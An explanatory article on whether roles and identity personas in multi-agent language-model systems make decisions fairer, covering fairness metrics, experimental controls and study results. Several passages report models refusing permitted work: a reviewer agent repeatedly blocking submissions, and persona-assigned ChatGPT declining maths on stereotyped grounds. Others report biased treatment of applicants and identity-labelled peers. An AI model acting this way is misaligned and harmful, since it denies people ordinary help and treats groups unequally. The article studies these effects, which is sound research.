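# Do Assigned Roles and Personas Make Groups of Language-Model Agents Fairer?

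## What roles, personas and fairness mean in a group of language-model agents

In a multi-agent language-model system, several instances of a language model work on one task, each under its own instructions, and together produce a single answer or decision. Researchers have tried such systems on code generation, fact-checking, medical diagnosis and simulated hospital triage. Designers commonly assign each agent a part, such as checking the others' work, defending a principle or speaking as a member of some social group. When the group decides who gets a hospital bed or a loan, it matters whether these assignments make the decision fairer or less fair. Researchers use both "role" and "fair" in several senses, so studies that share a word often measure different things.

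### How several agents reach one decision

An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and message history that can exchange messages or take actions, such as searching a database. Agents in a group often share the same underlying model. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that about four in five of their 151 distinct designs ran all the agents on one base model.

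The agents then differ in the text they are given. A developer writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation, and the role is a sentence or a paragraph in that block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its guide *Prompting best practices* that even a single sentence focuses the model's behaviour and tone. A role can also come with real restrictions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each subordinate agent has its own system prompt, tools, permissions and context window (the text the model can draw on at a given moment). An "auditor" may therefore receive different information from the other agents, as well as a different job title.

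The simplest way to combine agents is a pipeline, in which each agent does one stage of the work and passes the result on. The output of the last stage is the group outcome. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, built a triage pipeline in which four assessors rate how ill each patient is, three allocators decide who gets a bed, and two auditors review the allocations.

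In multi-agent debate, all the agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In 72.2% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted, every agent received every other agent's messages. Other designs limit who receives messages, for example by using a chain, where each agent builds on the one before it, or a star, where one central agent collects messages from the others.

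A debate needs a way to settle on an answer. Of the 97 designs with a formal rule for this, 46.4% took a majority vote and 20.6% continued until all agents agreed, usually up to a cap on rounds. The alternative is to have a judge, a separate agent that reads the debate and makes the final decision, as 39.1% of all 151 designs did. The choice affects how much influence any one role can have. A principle written into a judge's prompt directly affects every decision, while the same principle in the prompt of one voter among five directly affects only that vote and can influence the other four only through the messages that voter writes.

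### Functional roles, value roles and identity personas

A functional role gives an agent a job in the process: "You are the auditor; flag any bed allocation that clinical need does not justify." A value role gives it a principle or disposition. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), a study of how language models judge divisions of resources, used the prompt "You are a generous person who cares about the well-being of others." An identity persona gives the agent a gender, race, age or other social identity: "You are a 70-year-old woman."

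The auditor's prompt changes the agent's task, and the generous person's prompt changes what the agent should aim for. "You are a 70-year-old woman" specifies neither a task nor an aim, so any effect it has on a decision must come from associations with older women that the model learned in training.

The research literature uses "persona" more loosely. Motger and colleagues apply the word to any characteristic of an agent apart from its function, and they sort these characteristics into background, personality and stance. By that definition, a phishing expert, a stubborn debater and a devil's advocate all have personas. When a paper reports that personas improve debate, those personas may therefore have specified expertise or temperament but no social identity. Prompts also combine different kinds of description. If a designer adds "a female auditor who puts the worst-off first" and the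 decisions shift, the cause could be the agent's gender, its role as an auditor or the instruction to put the worst-off first.

Designers assign roles mainly to divide labour and to diversify views, and neither reason has much to do with fairness. According to Anthropic, the benefits of subordinate agents include keeping side work out of the main conversation, limiting which tools an agent can use and helping to control costs. Diversity matters because agents with the same model and the same prompt tend to produce similar answers, and a debate among them can then reinforce a shared misconception. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes role differentiation as the usual remedy, because different collaborative personas, sides of the argument or methods of reasoning should catch different errors.

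Assigned roles have mixed effects even on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran a debate with one agent arguing for an answer, one arguing against it and a judge. With Claude 3.5 in all three roles, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 54.24%, compared with 44.42% for the same model alone. With Pixtral, an open-weight model from 2024, the same arrangement lowered accuracy on questions about real-world images from 70.25% to 62.24%. A debate also uses more computation than a single answer, which may explain some or all of the gain with Claude.

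### Three things called fairness

Fairness, in its most familiar sense, means that a system gives equal treatment to the people it makes decisions about. For example, two patients with the same injuries but different nationalities should get the same decision about a hospital bed. A measured difference in how the system treats social groups is called a disparity, and most worries about biased AI concern disparities.

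A second sense of fairness concerns how a group divides resources, regardless of who receives them. The group may, for example, divide them evenly, maximize the total benefit (a utilitarian division), or give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off (a prioritarian one). These principles conflict when some recipients can make better use of a resource than others. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), which studies negotiating agents that hold such principles, argues that this kind of fairness is a property of the whole negotiation rather than of any single agent. That is a reason to measure the group outcome even when only one agent has a role.

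The third sense of fairness is equal influence among the agents, which means that the group weighs a contribution by its content rather than by the label on its sender. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found, for instance, that agents treated colleagues with male or white personas as less trustworthy. Such bias matters even if language models don't mind being ignored, because a group that discounts one agent's messages may make its decision without the information in them. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) studies a related property, the respectfulness of agents' messages and the quality of their explanations, and also defines it by observable behaviour. In its simulated negotiations, tone and justification changed whether an agent accepted a proposal even when the proposed split stayed the same.

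Showing that a group of agents is fair in one of these senses does not show that it is fair in another. For example, a panel may weigh all its members' arguments equally and then agree unanimously to reject qualified women, and a system may treat men and women identically but give everything to one person. Research rarely connects these senses. Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, reviewed 18 studies and found nine aimed at reducing social bias, five concerned with ethics and trustworthiness in general, and four about dynamics between agents. The studies of dynamics measured behavior such as conformity, in which an agent abandons its own answer for another agent's, but seldom connected it to disparities between demographic groups. Yang-Smith and colleagues conclude that results cannot be compared across the three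 kinds of study.

### Measuring fairness

For yes-or-no decisions, let $\hat Y = 1$ mean that the system approves a person, and let $A$ be the person's group, coded 0 or 1. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

The difference between the two sides is the parity gap. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* why closing this gap does not ensure fairness. A lender could satisfy parity by approving the creditworthy applicants in one group and the same percentage of applicants in the other group regardless of creditworthiness. And if the two groups repay at different rates, a lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would violate parity.

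Their alternative, equalized odds, brings in the correct answer $Y$, such as whether the person would in fact repay:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $y = 1$, the formula requires that qualified people have the same chance of approval in both groups. Hardt and colleagues call this requirement alone equal opportunity. With $y = 0$, the formula requires the same for unqualified people. Checking either requirement means knowing $Y$, but many experiments on language models use invented applicants, who never repay a loan or default on it.

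Matched pairs avoid that difficulty. The experimenter writes a case $x_i$ twice, changing only one demographic detail from $a$ to $a'$, and counts how often the outcome changes over $n$ pairs:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat Y(x_i, a) \neq \hat Y(x_i, a')\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two outcomes differ and 0 when they match. Using GPT-4o-mini, Arslan found divergent outcomes in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%) when one model made the whole decision and in 70 of 1,152 (6.1%) with the nine-agent pipeline, a difference well within chance. Arslan reasons that only the changed attribute can explain a divergence, since the twins are otherwise identical. This holds only if the system gives the same answer whenever it sees the same case, and language models often don't. $D$ also doesn't show which twin did better. It is the same whether the man did better in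 all eighty divergent pairs or in only forty of them, so a study should also report the direction of the differences.

For divisions of a resource, the usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If $n$ recipients get amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar x$, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |x_j - x_k|}{2n^2 \bar x}$$

$G$ is 0 when the split is even and $1 - 1/n$ when one recipient gets everything, which approaches 1 in a large group. If four people receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, the absolute differences over all ordered pairs add up to 20 and the denominator is $2 \times 16 \times 2.5 = 80$, so $G$ is $20/80 = 0.25$.

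Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, used this formula to measure how equally each of 20 language models handed out tasks to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. They counted every task received as a unit of welfare and reported $1 - G$, so a higher score means more equal. They also measured efficiency as successful answers relative to cost. A fixed rule that gave each task to the recipient with the fewest so far scored 0.959 on equality and 38.90 on efficiency, while a rule that favoured the best performers scored 0.250 and 122.19. The 20 models scored between 0.415 and 0.637 on equality.

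None of this bears on discrimination, because the recipients had only anonymous labels. The Gini coefficient does not depend on who holds which share. In the four-person example, if the men hold 4 and 3 units and the women hold 2 and 1, the men have 7 in total and the women have 3. If the men instead hold 4 and 1 and the women hold 3 and 2, each group has 5, but $G$ is still 0.25.

### A gap can close because one group loses

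A hypothetical panel of agents reviews loan applications from 100 men and 100 women and approves 60 of the men and 50 of the women. The designer then gives one agent the role of fairness auditor and reruns the panel on the same applications. This time the panel approves 52 men and 50 women. The table adds a third hypothetical outcome for comparison.

| Panel | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap | Total approved |
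| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the role | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 10 points | 110 |
| With the role | 52 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 2 points | 102 |
| Comparison case | 60 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 2 points | 118 |

With the role assigned, the gap between men and women fell by four-fifths, to 2 points, because eight fewer men got loans. No additional woman got one. A single run cannot rule out that this change was due to chance. In the comparison case the gap is also 2 points, but eight more women have loans, so the gap alone does not show whether women benefited.

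Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the first pattern levelling down, in which a system becomes more equal by making the better-off group worse off, even though the other group could gain without that loss. With a fixed number of hospital beds, one patient's loss may be necessary for another's gain, because a bed withheld from one can go to the other. In the loan example, the men's loss did not benefit the women. The extreme case is a panel that rejects everybody, which satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly.

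Levelling down happens in practice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out which groups see certain advertisements. The system reduced the variance that the settlement's metrics track, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

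Approval levels also don't show whether the eight men should have had loans. Suppose 50 of the men and 50 of the women are creditworthy, and the panel without the role approved 48 creditworthy men and 12 uncreditworthy ones. The parity gap with the role is 2 points whichever eight men lost out. If all eight were uncreditworthy, the role cut the approval rate for uncreditworthy men from 24% to 8%, and no creditworthy applicant lost a loan. If all eight were creditworthy, the approval rate for creditworthy men fell from 96% to 80%, and the panel still approved the same 12 uncreditworthy men.

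## How to test whether a role changed the outcome

In the loan example, approvals of men fell by eight after one agent became the fairness auditor. Attributing that fall to the role requires knowing what the same panel would have decided without it. Comparing a team with roles to a single agent can't show this, because the two also differ in the number of agents, the text they read and the computation they use.

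### Separating roles from extra agents

The question needs four versions of the system, run on the same cases with the same underlying model and the same amount of computation:

- one agent deciding alone
- several agents without roles
- several agents with neutral text as long as the role descriptions
- several agents with roles

Let $D$ be the disparity in each version, for instance the share of matched pairs whose outcome changes with the demographic detail. The change from one agent to a team with roles then splits into two parts:

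$$D_{\text{roles}} - D_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{(D_{\text{roles}} - D_{\text{no roles}})}_{\text{effect of roles}} + \underbrace{(D_{\text{no roles}} - D_{\text{one}})}_{\text{effect of adding agents}}$$

The version with neutral text tests whether a longer prompt changes the outcome by itself. If it does, the effect of roles should be measured against $D_{\text{neutral}}$ instead of $D_{\text{no roles}}$.

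A hypothetical lender shows why the no-role condition is needed. Suppose its model is unbiased and approves a borderline applicant with probability 0.9 on each call, whether the application carries a man's name or a woman's. Two applications that differ only in the name will still get different outcomes with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If five agents without roles decide independently and the majority wins, the chance of approval rises to 0.9914, and the chance of different outcomes falls to $2 \times 0.9914 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.017$. If five agents with roles gave different outcomes on 3% of pairs, their rate would be lower than the single agent's but higher than that of five agents without roles.

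| System | Pairs with different outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| One agent | 18.0% |
| Five agents, no roles | 1.7% |
| Five agents with roles | 3.0% |

The extra agents cut the disparity by 16.3 points, and the roles raised it by 1.3. A study that ran only the single agent and the team with roles would wrongly credit the roles with the net drop of 15 points. Voting among the extra agents evened out random variation, which $D$ counts along with bias, so the disparity fell even though there was no discrimination to reduce.

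In experiments on accuracy, comparing a group of agents with personas only to a single agent can make the personas seem to help when they don't. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics problems. One agent got 87.1% right, and a vote among agents with personas such as mathematician, lawyer and economist got 93.7%, but a vote among five agents without personas got 94.0%. On medical questions, the personas may have helped. A two-round debate among agents that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2%, compared with 80.5% for the same debate without personas and 78.7% for one agent.

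### Equal prompts and equal computation

A no-role condition is hard to build because role prompts often contain more than a role. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, studied teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer working on competition mathematics. For the no-role condition, they kept the three agents, their order and the limit on calls, but used the same short prompt to tell each agent only that they were solving the problem together. With three open-weight models, first answers were no less accurate without roles.

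The teams could also submit answers to an evaluator, which told them whether they were right and gave a hint if they were wrong. Its replies normally reached the agents through a slot in the role prompts, so deleting those prompts would also delete the feedback. After a wrong first answer, teams of gemma-4 agents with roles went on to find the right one 22.2% of the time. Teams without roles did so 60.9% of the time if they saw the evaluator's replies and 5.1% if they didn't. A researcher who only deleted the role prompts would have compared 22.2% with 5.1% and concluded that roles quadruple a team's chance of recovering from an error.

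Teams with roles recovered less often than teams without them, largely because the reviewer kept refusing to submit answers. When Yang and colleagues kept every role prompt but submitted an answer in each cycle, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3% in a run on 400 problems. The same problem arises with an auditor who can send a loan decision back, because the role gives that agent both a job and power over how often the panel decides. A study has to vary the two separately to learn which one changed the disparity.

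Role descriptions also lengthen prompts, which is why the design includes neutral text. Another approach is to shorten the description. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) tested this with prompts tailored to a type of user, replacing a full profile of a beginner with one to three words, such as "simple". In comparisons suited to the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model 3% of the time on the original prompts, 16% with the added words and 77% with the full profile. Neutral paraphrases gave 6%, although most were longer than the prompts with the added words, so length alone does not explain the rise to 16%.

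The length of the agents' answers needs different treatment because a role can affect it. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas made Qwen models in particular write longer responses. It therefore treats response length as a mediator, a step on the path from persona to outcome. Comparing only responses of similar length would remove part of the effect under study. The same problem arises with computation. If an auditor's role makes the whole panel write more, holding the panel's total output constant measures the role's effect for a given amount of computation, while setting a common upper limit measures its effect in practice. Either effect is reasonable to study, but researchers should state which one they measured.

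Matching computation matters most when comparing a group with a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for questions that require combining several facts. One design split the budget among two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and that design averaged 36.5%. Teams do better on some other tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task without error by dividing it into single steps. None of these experiments measured disparity, but they show how much of an apparent team effect can come from a larger budget.

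### Swaps, fixed openings and repeated runs

Even with the right conditions, a difference between them can have causes other than the role. Five procedures deal with the commonest ones.

| Procedure | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pairs | Runs each case with both demographic details, in every condition | Differences between the cases |
| Role swapping | Exchanges the roles between agents | Peculiarities of the agent that held the role |
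| Counterbalancing | Puts each role in each speaking position equally often | Advantages of speaking early or late |
| Fixed opening answers | Writes the agents' first answers in advance | Differences in the quality of those answers |
| Repeated runs | Runs identical inputs several times | Chance variation |

Role swapping matters most when the agents differ in their models or tools. *ExRole* (2026) varied which agent held each role and the order in which the agents spoke, using the same 200 questions. The choice of actions differed 48 to 60 times as much between roles as between agents holding the same role, so the behaviour came from the role. Speaking order still affected the results, so it needs counterbalancing too.

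Fixing the agents' opening answers matters when a persona might change both how an agent argues and how other agents respond to it. Otherwise, a "female" agent that loses more arguments may have started with worse answers. *From Single to Societal* measures how often one persona group's initial answer becomes the final consensus. A difference in that rate is evidence of a persona effect only if both groups start with equally good answers.

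Repeated runs are necessary even at a temperature of zero, where temperature is the setting that controls randomness in the model's output. Yang and colleagues set it to zero and used identical prompts in two conditions up to the evaluator's first verdict, but those verdicts agreed on only 1,496 of 1,598 problems. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) improves on a single run per condition by testing each debate format on the same 20 events with the same five random seeds, which gave 100 matched runs to compare.

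Repeats also show how much of $D$ is bias rather than chance. If the invented lender processed the same man's application twice, the two outcomes would differ 18% of the time, as often as the outcomes for a man and a woman. In a system with several stages, such as the triage pipeline of assessors, allocators and auditors, each repeat must run the whole pipeline, because a chance difference in an early rating can change every later step.

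### AgentFairBench

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these controls to hiring, lending and hospital triage. Its 48 short profiles, 24 of them for hiring, contained no name, pronoun, age or location. The researchers added six names to each profile in turn, each suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model saw one version per call and returned a yes-or-no decision and a score. The score ran from 0 to 100 for a job candidate and from 1 to 5 for a loan's interest rate or a patient's urgency. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 such decisions in June and August 2026.

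The prompts differed in one instruction, which told the model to decide directly, reason step by step first, simulate a panel, or say whether to seek more information before deciding. A fifth instruction served as a length control. In the panel condition, the model simulated an advocate and a sceptical reviewer deliberating and reaching a consensus in a single call. This condition therefore tests role instructions within one agent and can't show what two agents exchanging messages would do.

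The table gives the hiring results for direct decisions and for the panel. The score spread is the average gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores. The flip rate is the share of profiles on which the decision about a group's candidate differed from the decision about the white man, for the group with the most differences.

| Model | Score spread, direct | Score spread, panel | Flip rate, direct | Flip rate, panel |
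| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 11.55 | 11.03 | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Sonnet | 5.62 | 5.06 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Fable | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.02 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 0% |

The panel had no consistent effect. Llama's scores became almost uniform, but the other three models' spreads barely changed. Sonnet flipped on only three fewer of the 24 profiles, and Haiku flipped slightly more often. The panel narrowed the spread in Haiku's lending decisions from 0.78 to 0.69 points on the five-point scale but widened it in triage from 0.61 to 0.72.

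### Why six groups spread wider than two runs

Haiku's spread of 11.55 points across the six names is large enough to suggest serious discrimination, but some of it may be random variation. When Morla and colleagues repeated identical prompts, Haiku returned the same score only 34.8% of the time. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread with the difference between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for substantial disparity. The comparison was faulty because the highest and lowest of six scores tend to lie further apart than two scores do, even when all of them come from the same distribution.

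The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Draw $k$ scores independently from one distribution, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a score is at most $x$, and let $R_k$ be the highest score minus the lowest. A point $x$ lies between the lowest and the highest unless all the scores fall at or below it, which has probability $F(x)^k$, or all fall above it, which has probability $(1-F(x))^k$. Adding up the remaining probability over every $x$ gives the expected length of the range:

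$$\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[1 - F(x)^k - (1 - F(x))^k\right] dx$$

For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $1.128\sigma$ for two scores and $2.534\sigma$ for six, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_6]}{\mathbb{E}[R_2]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

If chance variation has a standard deviation of 4 points, two identical runs differ by 4.5 points on average, and the highest and lowest of six equally treated groups differ by 10.1. Comparing more versions also makes chance differences more likely in yes-or-no decisions. The unbiased lender treats twins differently 18% of the time, but six versions of one application would get mixed decisions 46.9% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

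To correct the comparison, Morla and colleagues used repeated calls to estimate how widely six scores would spread by chance, then divided the observed spread of six scores by that estimate. For Haiku's hiring decisions, the ratio was 0.98 when it decided directly and 0.99 with the panel, about what chance alone would produce. Across 40 sets of results, the ratio was above 1 in 32 with the faulty comparison and in 10 with the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from Llama, whose answers varied so little between repeated calls that the estimate of chance variation was close to zero.

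### What remained in hiring

Even when the spread in scores is no wider than chance would produce, there may be a small preference that recurs across profiles. To look for one, Morla and colleagues averaged each group's scores over all the profiles and measured how far apart the six averages were. They then shuffled the name labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled averages were at least as far apart. After a correction for 34 such tests, four results remained statistically significant, all in hiring: Sonnet and Llama deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable with the panel.

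White men's names had the lowest average in all four, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest group. The standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between identical calls. Decisions followed the same pattern in Sonnet's direct condition, where 50.0% of the white men's applications and 64.6% of the Black women's advanced to interview. When Haiku reasoned step by step, it narrowly missed the threshold, and Black men's names instead had the lowest average, 4.54 points below the highest group.

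Two similar results can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so the fact that Fable crossed it only with the panel and Llama only without it doesn't show that the panel created a preference in Fable and removed one from Llama. Showing a role effect requires testing the change itself, profile by profile, with a larger sample. With 24 profiles and two runs of each, the shuffling test would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations 98% of the time but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which would detect the smaller shift 97% of the time.

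The length control gave Haiku a hiring ratio of 0.96, close to the 0.98 for direct decisions, so the extra text had little effect on the spread. However, the control's wording is a poor model for fairness studies because it includes "apply the stated criteria uniformly", which is itself a fairness instruction. At 107 characters, the control was also as long as the step-by-step instruction but about a third shorter than the panel instruction.

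Names are an imperfect stand-in for race. Ten volunteers recognized the intended race every time, but they also read Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and never read white-coded names that way. In 95% of ratings, they took Hispanic-coded names to belong to people born abroad. A model that gives a lower score to such a name might be responding to race, class, presumed nationality or unfamiliarity. White men's names were also among the harder ones to pronounce, which could help explain their low scores, although removing the names with the hardest surname didn't change the direction of three of the four results. With only five names per group, the test can't fully separate a reaction to the group from a reaction to particular names.

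### Questionnaires and conduct in conversation

Many fairness tests give a model multiple-choice questions about social groups and score the answers for bias, rather than asking it to make decisions about applicants. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, examined how stable those scores are. They gave two such questionnaires to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the options appeared, for example with letters, numbers or bullets, and in whether the model stated its answer before or after its reasons. They ran each format five times.

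For a typical model and topic, format accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. On one scale, where 0 means no bias and the extremes are −1 and 1, GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 for sexual orientation in one format and 0.005 in another. Because the only other source of variation was randomness between repeated runs, format can account for a large share of the variation even when it changes scores only slightly. GPT-5.5's score for gender identity stayed between 0.080 and 0.116 in every format, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 had most-biased and least-biased scores of opposite sign on any topic. Still, a researcher who adds an auditor role and also changes the answer format could easily mistake the format's effect for the role's.

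Tang and colleagues propose measuring what agents do in a conversation instead. They used questions from three fairness tests to start about 8 million conversations between two copies of the same model, drawn from eight open-weight models. One copy, the identity agent, could receive a race, age or gender, and the other had no identity. Both answered, then saw the previous round's answers without being told which was their own, and answered again. The measure is the shift rate, the probability that an agent moves to its peer's last answer after a disagreement:

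$$\lambda = \Pr\left(o_{\text{agent}}^{\text{now}} = o_{\text{peer}}^{\text{before}} \mid o_{\text{agent}}^{\text{before}} \neq o_{\text{peer}}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $o$ is the answer an agent chose. A high shift rate alone says nothing about fairness, since some models give way more readily than others. Tang and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate for an agent with no demographic identity from the rate for the same agent with one, which is a no-role comparison. To find out how the other agent reacts to a label, they compared shift rates with the label shown and hidden:

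$$\left[\lambda_{\text{Black, shown}} - \lambda_{\text{Black, hidden}}\right] - \left[\lambda_{\text{White, shown}} - \lambda_{\text{White, hidden}}\right]$$

Subtracting the hidden rate removes any effect of how the identity agent argues, and leaves the effect of the label that its peer reads.

When the prompt told the agent that it was a person with a given identity, 10 of the 48 combinations of model and identity showed a significant effect on all three tests, and in all 10 the identity made the agent less willing to switch. Most of these involved "Black" or "Older" and came from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. In six combinations, agents labelled Black, Older or Female also held their positions more than their counterparts labelled White, Young or Male. Agents reacted less often to a peer's label. In comparisons between paired groups, only GLM 4.7 Flash responded consistently on all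 three tests. It gave way more to a peer labelled Black than to one labelled White, and more to one labelled Female than to one labelled Male. The label "Older" had a consistent effect in two other models. Qwen3 30B was less willing to give way to a peer introduced as an older person's AI assistant than to one with no demographic label. Phi-4 Mini was less receptive to a peer introduced as an older person than to one introduced as an older person's AI assistant.

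Agreement across three tests makes chance an unlikely explanation for these patterns, but the design leaves other gaps. The identity agent chose its own opening answer, so its identity could affect which questions led to disagreement as well as how it behaved afterwards. Fixing the opening answers would solve this. All the conversations also used one prompt format, which cancels out any effect the format has on every agent equally but doesn't rule out that an identity matters more in one format than in another. Finally, the shift rate measures how agents respond to each other, not what the group decides. An agent that is harder to persuade will make a panel's decisions fairer if it is resisting a biased answer and less fair if it is defending one.

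## What an identity persona does to the agent that receives it

An identity persona can also change the quality of an agent's answer before any other agent reads it. Most of the evidence comes from agents working alone, so other agents' reactions do not affect the results.

### Stereotyped refusals in 2023

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning about how personas affect what models write about social groups. The study gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT 90 personas and asked it for statements, mostly negative ones, about countries, religions, races and other subjects. On an automated toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 as "a good person" and 0.62 as "a bad person". Most of the other personas were named public figures, so the study is weak evidence about social identities.

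In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 identity personas to ChatGPT-3.5, such as "a physically-disabled person", "a Jewish person" and "a woman", and tested it on 24 sets of problems in mathematics, law, medicine, programming and other fields. They averaged nine runs for each persona, three with each of three wordings. Their baseline was the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

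Average accuracy fell by more than 35% relative to the baseline with both the disabled and religious personas. A relative loss of 35% would reduce an accuracy of 60% to 39%. With the religious persona, accuracy fell by 69% on college chemistry but only 11% on high-school world history. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall loss.

The model often refused to answer. One response read, "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". Yet when asked directly whether disability is related to mathematical ability, the same model answered that it is not. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. They did not explain every difference in accuracy. The Trump supporter persona was 39% less accurate than the Obama supporter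 persona on the college mathematics questions that both answered, though that figure comes from one run on at most 99 questions.

Some of the loss came from the model following the prompt. One wording told it to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona" without specifying those abilities, so the model relied on its own absurd assumptions about what a disabled person can do. The wording also changed the size of the loss, which for ChatGPT-3.5's disabled persona averaged 40% across the three wordings and 53% with the worst one.

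Gupta and colleagues then tried to reduce the personas' harmful effects with further instructions. They told the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as no less competent than any other human. These instructions had little or no effect, except that the last widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Adding relevant expertise to the persona did help, for instance by turning the disabled person into "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. They doubted that this would generalize, because a chatbot's designer can't know what users will ask. It is more practical for a triage or lending panel, whose task is known.

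A smaller test of the other models used 12 personas, one wording and one run. GPT-4-Turbo did significantly worse or better than the human baseline with five of the personas, Llama 2 with ten, and a newer version of ChatGPT-3.5 with all 12.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) found no general gain in accuracy that might lead designers to accept some risk from personas. It tested 162 roles, mostly occupations and relationships such as "mother", on 2,410 factual questions. Across four families of open-weight models, none of the roles made models significantly more accurate than they were without one. Masculine roles such as "father" did slightly better than feminine ones. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than picking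 at random.

### Smaller effects in newer models, with exceptions

A persona changes the wording of a prompt as well as the identity in it, and wording alone can affect a model's answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, therefore compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models they tested, accuracy varied more between personas than between paraphrases. If scores were normally distributed, chance alone would make the range over 162 prompts about 30% wider than the range over 30, but some gaps were far too large for this to explain. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 points higher with its best persona than with its worst, a fascist. Averaged over three tests, the gap between best and worst was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4.

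Refusals have become rarer in some model families. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 15 identity personas to 16 open-weight models. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time, Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of the time, almost entirely because of the personas. The older Llama models refused often whether the persona was Black (47.85% on average) or white (41.49%), which suggests that most of these refusals were triggered by any mention of race rather than by an assumption that one race is less able.

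The choice of identity can matter very little for recent frontier models. On questions about Igbo culture, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that their scores differed by at most 0.8 points between personas. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.1 to 12.8 points depending on the persona, so having one mattered more than which one it was. Personas can also make a model less accurate. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 consistently classified texts worse with personas than without, while GPT-OSS and Mistral sometimes did better.

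Recent models still respond strongly to role text in other ways. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* tested eight models with and without roles, mostly professional ones, taken from real users' conversations. The roles often made answers more expert, but compliance with checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, fell by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in GPT-5.4 and 30 in Llama 3.3 70B. An agent that doesn't follow its output format can disrupt a panel even if its reasoning is sound.

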